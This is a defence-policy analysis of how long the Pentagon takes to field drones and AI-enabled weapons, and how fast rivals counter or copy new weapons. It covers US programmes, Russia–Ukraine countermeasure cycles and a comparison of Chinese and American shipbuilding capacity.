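The main doubt is whether small drones have enough range for a war over Taiwan. In Ukraine, they have done much of their damage close to the front line. The winner of the Pentagon's first big contest for small attack drones trails a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Ships or aircraft would have to bring such drones within range, unless the drones were already on Taiwan when the fighting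 started.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, wants to use drones to turn the strait into a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet. But he has also warned against concentrating on short-range drones, because his command covers an area about 8,000 miles across.

To fly farther, a drone needs either more fuel and a larger airframe or a smaller warhead. Iran's Shahed-136 can fly more than 1,000 kilometres with a warhead of about 50 kilograms, while a Tomahawk cruise missile carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms. About nine Shaheds would have to get through to deliver as much explosive as one Tomahawk, and their smaller explosions may still do less damage to a large warship than a single big one.

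These objections are strong against relying on the smallest drones but weaker against precise mass in general, which includes larger weapons. The Pentagon has already shifted toward larger attack drones, which are the focus of Replicator's successor, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. These should take longer to field than small quadcopters, so delivery figures for small drones overstate how quickly the Pentagon could field weapons for a war in the Pacific.

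### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its money

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. The group's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. The administration requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular defence budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Defense One also said the group lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit so much money in a year. Reconciliation would give the group up to five years to commit it, so even full approval would not have meant $54.6 billion of weapons in 2027.

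Much of the money was not for drones anyway. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives a breakdown of $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Countering enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and systems for drones to work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

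Military Times treats this as separate from the roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money that Hegseth sought in October, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the $53.6 billion as part of the reconciliation request. MeriTalk is probably right, since adding the $1 billion in the regular budget gives exactly $54.6 billion. Counting both would nearly double the programme's apparent size.

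Congress had not approved the large request by late November 2026. The House had passed a budget resolution allowing $60 billion for all defence reconciliation spending, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). After the November elections, McDougall judged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

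The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, a large increase on $225.9 million but only about a twentieth of the request. Congress had already approved $2.5 billion for small drones in its 2025 reconciliation law. Just over $1 billion of that went to the smallest attack drones through a programme called Drone Dominance.

### What Drone Dominance had delivered

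The Drone Dominance programme buys first-person-view drones, which are small drones that a pilot steers through a camera. Hegseth ordered it in July 2025, and the first contest took place in February and March 2026. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, described it at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Twenty-five companies brought drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where about 100 service members flew them on realistic missions for two weeks and scored them. Metz planned three more contests at six-month intervals, each with larger orders, lower prices and harder missions.

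He told the senators that the winners would receive orders for 30,000 drones within days and deliver them within five months. The record shows how far that plan slipped:

| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Metz's plan for August | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Early June | 20,000 | about 2,960 |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 |

The June figures come from Tech Times and the August figures from Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Between the two dates, companies delivered about 4,000 drones a month. At that rate, they would reach 30,000 around the end of December, ten months after the contest instead of five.

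Only three of the eleven companies had delivered everything by late August. Roblin attributes most of the delay to shortages of motors, batteries and other parts that comply with American restrictions on Chinese components. Neros, the first company to complete its order, had already specialised in mass production. This is good evidence that a country can select a working drone and pay for it without having the factories to make it quickly.

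LUCAS, an American attack drone modelled on the Shahed-136, is a larger weapon and a more encouraging case. Kumar, who left the Pentagon early in 2025, said her side had started work on it. The first American squadron of such drones deployed to the Middle East in December 2025, and by early March 2026 American forces had used hundreds of attack drones against Iran. The United States therefore took at least about 14 months to get from early work to using hundreds in combat. It had a foreign design to copy, an advantage it would not have with a weapon that AI had designed from scratch.

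### Contracts, prototypes and fielded forces

Counting contracts as deliveries is a common error that overstates how fast a country can field weapons. In March, Metz's planned orders for the United States came to 30,000 drones. By June, the companies had shipped about a tenth as many, and the Pentagon had formally accepted only 1,040, so the plan was nearly 30 times the number of usable weapons. In August, all of three companies' deliveries were still awaiting inspection. Those delays may be bureaucratic, but some of the drones may have had faults.

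Delivery totals can also mislead by combining different kinds of equipment. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to the Middle East that year for about $782 million (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). More than 24,000 of these were for defence against drones, and just over 1,300, about 5 percent, were attack drones.

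Another error is to treat prototypes as fielded forces. A director of the Defense Innovation Unit described Replicator as a "prototype effort" that the armed services would take over. A successful demonstration shows that a weapon works with its makers nearby, but not that a brigade can keep hundreds of them charged, repaired and supplied while under attack.

Even a trained unit may be reassigned. In 2026 the Army decided to end one airborne battalion's specialised drone mission and return it to ordinary infantry duties. *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026) reports that several members of Congress questioned the decision. The soldiers keep their knowledge for a while, but the Army loses a unit organised to use it.

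The Pentagon is only now forming permanent organisations for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it had begun to introduce new military job specialties for these weapons in September 2026. It aims to establish a command for them by October 2027, more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator. Units can fight with new weapons before the specialties and command are in place, though probably not as well.

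The timings from the two programmes, stage by stage, are as follows:

| Stage | Replicator | Drone Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | About 8 months to name the first weapon, 15 for the second group | About 7 months to prepare the contest, 2 weeks to hold it |
| Contract | Overlapped with selection | Planned for days, but one of 11 winners had no order after 3 months |
| Production | Unfinished after nearly 2 years | 60 percent of orders delivered after more than 5 months |
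| Software | 6 months to gather data, with swarm software unfinished after 2 years | Harder autonomy tasks left to later contests |
| Delivery to units | Hundreds of drones in nearly 2 years | Many drones awaiting inspection after more than 5 months |

### The stages that better AI would shorten

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI shortens any of these stages, so any estimate has to rest on what caused the delays. Software should benefit most, because AI can write and check code, run simulated battles and sort test data, which might cut months of engineering to weeks. But Replicator's data collection took six months partly because separate offices held the data, and a better model wouldn't give engineers permission to use it. Allen also noted that Ukrainians updated drone software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years. Ukraine did this without better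 AI than America's, so most of the difference must come from how the two organisations work.

Selection offers smaller savings. Simulation could eliminate poor designs early, but the contest at Fort Benning took only two weeks out of more than seven months. AI can draft a contract, but Congress still has to approve the money. In production, the immediate problem was a lack of parts, so a better design helps only if it needs fewer of the scarce parts.

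AI could make training much quicker. The operators in the first contest had just two hours of training on each drone, and drones that steer themselves might require less. But schools and training ranges still need their own supply of drones. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that some weapons should go to the training establishment before going to front-line forces. Those weapons count as deliveries but at first add nothing to the force in the field.

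Greater autonomy could even slow fielding, because a weapon that chooses more of its own actions needs more legal and safety review. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate hearing that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). A government at war might waive such reviews, but would then risk fielding thousands of weapons with the same undiscovered fault.

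Michael also put America's AI lead over China at six to twelve months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That matches the Mythos forecast. If the leader takes 24 months to field a weapon in useful numbers, then for the last 12 to 18 of those months the rival will have AI at least as good as the AI that designed it. The rival would still need time to use that AI, and might not know what to design against. But unless its lead is growing, the leader cannot assume that its AI will be as far ahead when its weapons reach the field as it was when they were designed.

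### A range for fielding time

Fielding a small, simple drone in numbers would plausibly take at least twelve months. Drone Dominance was on course to deliver 30,000 drones about ten months after its contest, and inspection and training would take at least a couple more months. A larger weapon that also needed new coordinating software and new kinds of units could take 48 months, roughly the time between Replicator's announcement and the planned start of the Autonomous Warfare Command.

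Most weapons that would matter in the Pacific fall between those cases. Replicator produced only hundreds of weapons in nearly two years, even though some of its designs already worked. Completing the orders and the software in another year would be fairly quick. War would shorten the approvals but might worsen the shortages of parts. The estimated time to field weapons in numbers is therefore 12 to 48 months, most likely 24 to 36.

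## Estimating how fast the rival can counter or copy a new weapon

A leader that spends two or three years fielding a weapon could lose much of the benefit within weeks of using it. The best evidence on response time comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. The two armies have been adapting to each other since February 2022, and soldiers, officials and journalists have published the dates of many of these adaptations.

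### The steps of a response

The rival first has to notice that a new weapon is doing unusual damage. Its engineers diagnose how the weapon works, often from wreckage, and devise a fix. Factories produce the fix, and units then have to receive it and learn to use it. If the steps follow one another,

*R* = notice + diagnose + devise + produce + spread.

Some illustrative values, in weeks, show why certain responses take so much longer than others:

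| Step | Software or tactical fix | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnose | 2 | 2 |
| Devise | 2 | 8 |
| Produce | 0 | 26 |
| Spread | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 49 |

A unit can change the settings on a jammer it already owns, or move its ammunition farther from the front, without waiting for a factory. A new device needs parts, tooling and workers, and then trained operators.

Software fixes also arrive sooner when the programmers are close to the fighting. Patt (2024) told a House subcommittee in *Too Critical to Fail* that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that relied on outside companies struggled to reach 20 percent. He didn't define efficiency, and speed may explain only part of the gap, because the best units probably attract the best programmers.

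Copying a weapon lets the rival do similar damage in return but, unlike countering it, leaves the rival's own troops as exposed as before. Russia countered American guided shells without copying them, while Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones long before it had a good defence against them.

### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a target using GPS. Its hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent that August, according to a confidential Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells. The study attributed the drop to Russian jamming of satellite signals. The Kyiv Post reported these figures, citing the New York Times.

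That is a ninefold fall in seven months. If a weapon's lethality depended only on its hit rate, a fall of that size would cancel the nine-to-one advantage that Burdette and colleagues treat as a likely maximum.

Patt gave the same final figure but a much faster fall, from 70 percent when Ukraine first used the shells to 6 percent six weeks later. He attributed these figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation. Both accounts could be right if jamming ruined the shells' accuracy within weeks wherever it arrived but took months to spread, since the Ukrainian study covered three separate parts of the front. Patt counts from first use, whereas the study's hit rates start in January 2023, when Ukraine was already firing the shells.

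The data have other weaknesses. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal notes that crews fired far fewer shells late in the study and that nobody observed where many of them landed. The Kyiv Post suggests that some crews may have skipped the slow programming the shell requires. Guided shells from other countries also became less accurate, including some that didn't use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

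Even the starting rate of 55 percent may understate what the shell could do. DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, measured the shell's reliability at 97 percent. Reliability on a test range is not the same as hitting targets in battle, but some jamming or misuse may already have lowered the rate before January. The fall was probably real and mostly due to jamming, though its exact size and speed are uncertain.

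The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, gives a clearer sequence. Ukraine first used it in February 2023 and surprised the Russians, but its success rate dropped within weeks. American manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May, Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the success rate reached its lowest point in July. Russia's first counter therefore took weeks, the American fix about three months, and Russia's answer to the fix about two. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* cites leaked American documents on the problem, so the evidence doesn't come from Ukraine alone.

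JDAM still hit its target more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using it. Jamming affected some weapons even less. Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small guided bomb, in November 2023, and nearly 90 percent of those it dropped hit their targets, according to assessments written by April 2024. The British Storm Shadow missile resisted jamming because it can also navigate by matching the terrain below to a stored map. A designer who expects jamming can build in a second way to navigate, and the rival then needs more than a stronger jammer. But Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

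### Radio-controlled drones and jammers

*Jamming no longer works*, from Euromaidan Press, summarises one of the most detailed chronologies of the contest between drones and jammers, written by Ihor Shutyi, who commanded an electronic warfare company in a Ukrainian brigade. Late in 2022, his unit flew ordinary Chinese quadcopters near Donetsk with little interference, and one survived for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to another part of the front and lost three in two weeks. Because the unit had moved, these losses are a poor measure of how fast jamming spread, but they show how unevenly it was spread along the front.

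Ukraine's own response began slowly because officers didn't recognize the need for it, not because of engineering. Jammers reached Shutyi's brigade around September 2023, about three months before most of its officers thought they were needed. Infantry commanders at first saw no use for them, but urgently asked for them in December, when Russian first-person-view drones began constant attacks, including eleven on one position in a day.

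In 2024, the Russians made single-module drone jammers much less useful within a few months by spreading their drones across more radio frequencies. Early in the year, one module on a vehicle could often stop an attacking drone. By summer a vehicle needed four or five, and by autumn seven, which were too heavy for infantry to carry and drew too much power for a pickup truck.

Shutyi saw only part of the war, but Patt's estimates are similar. Patt estimated that a Ukrainian radio stayed useful for about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon stayed at peak effectiveness for about two weeks. A weapon can remain useful long after its peak, so two weeks is far too short as a general estimate of response time.

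### Fibre-optic drones

By the end of 2024, Russia had found a way around jamming with fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin glass cable back to the pilot and so have no radio link to jam. The idea was old; some Cold War anti-tank missiles used wires in the same way. Russia first used such drones at scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had invaded its Kursk region, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

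The first copies came quickly. By November the Ukrainian company 3DTech was preparing its first batch, UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* reports. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 7 April 2025 that Ukraine had certified more than 20 models since January and that eleven companies could make them, according to Euromaidan Press' *More than 20 new fibre-optic drones appeared in Ukraine in 2025* (2025). The total passed 60 in June, according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *Over 60 Types of “Fiber-Optic” Drones Approved for Service* (2025). The defence ministry announced on 21 August that it had passed 80, Espreso's *Ukraine greenlights over 25 new interceptor drone models* (2025) reports.

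Approving eighty designs in a year is impressive, but approval only lets the military use a drone and is weak evidence of how many it has. In March 2025, seven months after Kursk, the commander of one of Ukraine's best drone regiments estimated that about one unit in ten was using fibre-optic drones effectively. The leader of another team, which had received its first fibre-optic drones late that winter, said his pilots had models from several manufacturers to test and no simple routine for using them. Having many designs can slow the last step of a response, because each unit has to learn to use whichever models it receives.

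Ukraine was still behind in fibre-optic drones a year after Kursk. In August 2025 its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia led in both quantity and range of application (Euromaidan Press, 2025). In October a Ukrainian platoon commander told UNITED24 Media that Russian fibre-optic drones were better made because an industry produced them, while Ukraine relied more on volunteers. By February 2026 Ukraine's position had improved. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, judged that Ukraine now led in some respects, with one model reaching about 40 kilometres.

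Russia also found it hard to spread its own invention, the fibre-optic drone, through its forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv that still faced mainly radio-controlled drones in late September 2025. The brigade said this was because Russia lacked trained operators for fibre-optic drones.

Countering these drones has taken longer than copying them. Soldiers hang nets over roads, travel with shotguns and try to kill the drones' pilots. Each measure helps a little, but nets burn and Russian pilots have flown drones underneath them. In August 2025, Braszko of the US Army called the available countermeasures "limited at best" in *Fiber Optic Drones*. Sutea found no complete defense eighteen months after the drones appeared.

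The drones contributed to Ukraine's defeat in Kursk. Sutea calculates that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there, an unusual ratio in this war, and Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. Russia's advantage lasted well over a year but did not decide the wider war. Russia did not break through elsewhere, partly because the cable and its spool make a drone slower, heavier and easier to shoot.

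### Interceptors against Shaheds

Ukraine's other main problem is long-range attack drones. Russia makes its own versions of the Iranian Shahed and launches them at Ukrainian cities by the hundred. Ukraine responded partly with interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defense Forces' arsenal reinforced with new interceptor drones* reports more than 25 approved interceptor models by August 2025.

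Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The defence ministry credited both new air defence systems and improvements to existing ones.

Russia then made much greater use of jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for many of the interceptors. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that the jet-powered drones can leave a mobile gun crew as little as six seconds to react, compared with about a minute for slower drones. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, described reports of Russian production of a jet version in November 2025, months before the heavy attacks of late summer 2026. Ukraine knew of the threat early but still lacked a cheap defence in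 large numbers when the attacks came.

The results since then show both a fast response and its limits:

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per day | Share stopped | Not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 September | about 105 | 55% | about 47 |
| 22–28 November | about 161 | 77% | about 36 |

The September row uses totals from UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds* (2026), and the November row uses totals from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. In two months Ukraine halved the share of jet drones that escaped its defences. But Russia raised its daily launches by about half, so the number that escaped each day fell by only about a quarter.

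These are wartime claims by the defending side, and daily rates vary widely. On 30 September Ukraine's air force reported stopping 84 percent, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), four days after Zelensky gave the 55 percent figure for the month. The rate in the November row covers a single week and may not last.

The improvement is also little evidence of how well interceptor drones themselves work. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) has a misleading headline, since the 55 percent includes drones stopped by fighters, missiles and electronic warfare. F-16s and other fighters shot down a large share, and some new interceptors had destroyed "dozens" of jet drones by October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered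 drones, General Staff says*. Dozens is a small share when Russia launches more than a hundred a day. Ukraine has relied on expensive existing aircraft while it prepares to mass-produce the cheaper interceptors.

Russia has adapted to interceptors near the front as well. Shutyi says Ukrainian pilots were destroying Russian reconnaissance aircraft with small drones by mid-2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the first Russian detectors that warn an aircraft of a nearby interceptor appeared that autumn. In September 2025, a Ukrainian specialist reported that most aircraft of one common type, the Supercam, had them. Russia needed a few months to produce a countermeasure and about another year to fit it widely.

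### AI terminal guidance

AI terminal guidance is another way round jamming. The pilot selects a target and software flies the last part of the route, so losing the radio link near the target no longer matters. Both sides were working on this before fibre-optic drones spread. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2025 that autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware, which is why some Russian engineers turned to fibre-optic cable.

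Fibre-optic cable proved a more effective answer to jamming than AI did, which counts against the expectation that better AI will settle such contests. The cable's advantage may not last. Grossman and Goldman described Ukrainian drones in 2026 that use pixel lock, a simple form of terminal guidance, and at least one Ukrainian design combines automatic target recognition with a fibre-optic cable.

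Reliable data on hit rates for AI guidance is much harder to find than data on interception rates. A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS in 2025 that new software let one pilot control several drones and would shorten training by one or two months. The source had an obvious interest in promoting the software. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain and Ukraine were still at the stage of agreeing to share battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms. Terminal guidance probably helps in heavy jamming, but the evidence from this war doesn't show that it gives a lasting advantage to the side with better AI.

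### Inventing a countermeasure and supplying it

Inventing a countermeasure may take a small workshop a few weeks, but supplying an army depends on output. If *D* is the time to devise a fix, *N* the number of devices the army needs and *Q* monthly production, then the army has enough after about

*D* + *N*/*Q* months.

Suppose two armies each need 20,000 devices to counter a new weapon. The first designs the device in one month and makes 1,000 a month, so it finishes in 21 months. The second takes six months to design the same device but makes 10,000 a month, so it finishes in eight months, 13 months before the first.

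Something like this happened in Ukraine. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute, found that Russia adapted quickly to Ukrainian interceptors by flying its drones higher, repainting them and making them dodge, then used its larger industry to spread the changes fast. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, admitted that Russia had developed fibre-optic drones first and scaled them better, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*.

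National drone totals don't tell such a simple story. No independent body counts both sides' output, so the most comparable figures are statements by each government:

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no comparable figure | about 140,000 drones delivered |
| 2024 | more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones bought | more than 1.5 million drones delivered |
| 2025 | 4.5 million first-person-view drones planned | no comparable figure |
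| 2026 | 10 million drones a year | no comparable figure |

The Russian figures come from President Vladimir Putin. Ukraine's defence ministry gave the Ukrainian figures for 2024 and 2025, and Zelensky gave the 2026 figure in July, when he also set a target of 20 million a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The figures are hard to compare because they cover different categories, some are plans rather than deliveries, and a count gives a small quadcopter the same weight as a Shahed.

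Other evidence supports rapid growth in Ukraine. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, puts the revenue of Ukraine's drone companies at more than 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 and up to 100 billion in 2024. The defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. (That is a rise of about 270 percent, although the Kyiv Independent's headline made it 370.)

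Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) gives Russia's goal for 2025 as 1.4 million drones, but this looks like the target Putin had announced for 2024, a tenfold increase on 140,000. It also wrongly calls Shaheds Ukrainian, so its claim that Russia is three to six months behind Ukrainian innovations deserves little weight.

Ukraine at least matched Russia's reported drone deliveries in 2024 despite having a much smaller economy, so a larger industrial base doesn't guarantee more of every weapon. Russia's advantage was in particular products, such as fibre-optic drones and Shaheds. It concentrated production on these early and had good access to Chinese fibre suppliers.

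### Whether China would respond as fast

China could copy a cheap drone faster than Russia or Ukraine could. A speaker at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing said China had captured more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones, so it already has many of the production lines that Ukraine had to build. The main delay would be training units to use the copies.

Complex weapons take longer to copy, because commercial parts and a 3D printer are of little use in making a stealth aircraft or a nuclear reactor. America's F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's nearest equivalent, the J-20, in 2017. The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the atomic bomb even with stolen plans. These cases suggest that copying a complex weapon takes four to twelve years.

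A rival can make a complex weapon less effective without being able to build one. Ukraine received its first American Patriot air defence batteries in April 2023. *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, published by The War Zone, reports that about two years later Ukraine was having trouble intercepting Russian ballistic missiles that manoeuvred more in flight. It is unclear whether Russia changed the missiles or made more use of something they could already do.

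Differences in experience make the comparison with China more difficult. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for almost a year when Excalibur's accuracy collapsed, and Russia had invested in jamming for many years before that. Their armies were in daily contact, and both sides had captured wreckage and thousands of shots to learn from. China and the United States have no such experience fighting each other. In a war at sea, much of the wreckage would sink, and a navy might not know why its missiles had missed. China's first responses to a weapon it had never seen could therefore take longer than Russia's did.

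On the other hand, China has watched American weapons in use in Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns. Clark calls China a much more challenging opponent than Russia in electronic warfare, with a growing force of jamming aircraft and drones. American weapons may be harder to jam than they were in Ukraine, because American and allied aircraft can give them a more resistant form of GPS that Ukraine's old Soviet aircraft may not have been able to pass on. Both sides would probably open a war with countermeasures they had prepared in peacetime, and some of China's might work against existing weapons on the first day.

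A new weapon designed by AI would avoid most of that preparation. But it would still have to communicate, navigate and find its target, as older weapons do, and the rival could try to disrupt those functions with jammers, decoys and smoke without understanding the whole design. The leader would gain most from a weapon that didn't depend on anything the rival already knew how to disrupt, as Russia gained from fibre-optic drones.

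### AI on both sides of the contest

AI could help the leader repair a weapon as well as design it. Suppose the rival takes *c* weeks to counter each version of the weapon, and the leader then takes *f* weeks to restore it. The weapon works properly for a share of the time equal to

*c* ÷ (*c* + *f*).

Taking JDAM's first cycle as roughly four weeks to counter and twelve to fix gives 4 ÷ 16, or 25 percent. This treats the bomb as useless while Russia was jamming it, which is too harsh, but the formula makes it easy to compare different assumptions about AI:

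| Effect of AI | *c* | *f* | Share of time the weapon works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Leader four times as fast | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Leader four times as fast, rival twice as fast | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Both four times as fast | 1 | 3 | 25% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the share doesn't change. The leader benefits only from the difference in speedup, and a rival whose AI is six to twelve months behind might still find a weakness in a guidance system nearly as fast as the leader could.

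American bureaucracy could waste even a large advantage. Patt testified that the Pentagon's security approval for new software can take months or years, and often has to be repeated when another office wants the same program. Ukrainian officials likewise described a slow process for getting American weapons fixed. A senior American defence official rejected this, saying fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. The JDAM fix took about three months, which is closer to the Ukrainian account. An AI system that wrote the fix in an afternoon would have saved perhaps a few weeks.

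AI has less effect on responses that need new hardware. In the earlier illustration, a new device took 49 weeks, including ten for diagnosis and design. Making those two steps four times as fast would save seven and a half weeks, or 15 percent. The same improvement would cut a seven-week software response by three weeks, or 43 percent. A rival with more factories can instead shorten production, the longest step.

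The leader might do better by using AI to design many variants, so that each countermeasure works against only a few of them. *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine approved 413 new uncrewed aircraft designs in the first half of 2026. Using many variants works best for software and small drones. For larger weapons, every variant that needs different parts makes production, training and repair harder, and the leader already has fewer factories than its rival.

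### A range for response time

Response time depends so heavily on the kind of weapon and response that a single range would be misleading. In months from the rival's first knowledge of the weapon, reasonable estimates are:

| Response | Range | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Software or tactical change using existing equipment | 0.5 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| New hardware against a cheap weapon, or a copy of one | 6 to 18 | 9 to 12 |
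| New hardware against a complex weapon | 12 to 48 | 24 to 36 |
| Copy of a complex weapon | 48 to 144 | 72 to 120 |

The JDAM, Excalibur and radio cases support the range for software and tactics. The range for cheap weapons relies mainly on fibre-optic drones, which Ukraine began copying within three months but took about a year to come close to matching. These drones also show that some countermeasures take longer than eighteen months. The estimates for complex weapons are much less certain because they rely on a handful of cases, one of which, the Patriot, may have involved no new hardware.

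A new American weapon that relied on radio links or satellite navigation would probably face a partial countermeasure within one to three months. A weapon that existing equipment couldn't disrupt might keep most of its advantage for nine months or longer.

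## Measuring how much the rival could build

Once a rival knows what it needs, its response depends on how much it can make. The most quoted measure of China's advantage comes from a 2023 US Navy briefing slide, which puts China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.25 million tons and America's at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 (Trevithick, *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*). Most of that tonnage is tankers, bulk carriers and container ships, so the ratio doesn't show that China could build 232 warships for every American one, which would make an offset of three or even five worthless.

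The Navy told Trevithick that its intelligence office had compiled the slide from public sources and hadn't meant it as a detailed study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding. At least one of the slide's other estimates looks wrong. The slide puts naval work at more than 70 percent of Chinese shipbuilding revenue. The state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) builds nearly all of China's modern warships, but it earned only 23 percent of its revenue from defence in 2023, according to *Ship Wars*, a study by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2025) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation.

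The Chinese tonnage is about right. Funaiole and colleagues counted 164 million gross tons of merchant ships from Chinese yards between 2019 and 2024, or 27 million a year. The ratio is unreliable, because America builds so few merchant ships that small changes in its output move the ratio enormously. In 2024 China built about 53 percent of the world's merchant tonnage and the United States 0.11 percent, a ratio of about 480. Funaiole (2026) reported in *Charting a New Course*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that in 2025 China's share was still above 53 percent and American output was "effectively none". The ratio for that year is close to infinite, even though American naval yards were still building destroyers and submarines.

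### From merchant tonnage to warships

A merchant ship's gross tonnage measures the space inside it, while a warship's tonnage is usually its displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside. Warships also take far more work to build for their size. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one aircraft carrier takes a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. A supertanker measures about 160,000 gross tons, and China's newest carrier, the Fujian, displaces about 80,000 tons. On those figures, a ton of carrier takes as much work as 20 gross tons of tanker, so China's 23.25 million tons would equal about 1.2 million tons of warship a year.

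Converting by cost gives a much lower figure. Unofficial estimates put the Fujian at $6 billion to $8 billion, against $130 million to $140 million for a new supertanker, so one carrier costs the same as 43 to 62 tankers. At that rate, China's merchant capacity is equivalent to only 190,000 to 270,000 tons of carrier a year. Cost better reflects the work required of the whole industry, because it includes the radars, aircraft-launching gear and other equipment that a shipyard buys from elsewhere. Destroyers carry more equipment per ton than carriers do, so the equivalent tonnage of destroyers would be lower still.

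Most Chinese yards have never built a warship. Funaiole and colleagues sorted the 307 yards that were active between 2019 and 2024 by their ties to the navy:

| Kind of yard | Yards | Merchant output, millions of gross tons | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 28.1 | 17% |
| Other CSSC yards | 23 | 37.5 | 23% |
| Yards owned by other state firms | 46 | 39.3 | 24% |
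| Private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 59.3 | 36% |

The 12 warship yards together build an average of 4.7 million gross tons of merchant ships a year. Counting only those yards would cut the slide's ratio from 232 to about 47.

A shipyard that can build a hull may still lack the equipment to complete the ship. If each ship needs *n* units of an input and the country can supply *S* units a year, that input limits output to *S*/*n* ships a year. Annual output can't exceed the lowest of these limits across engines, radars, missiles, dock space and skilled workers.

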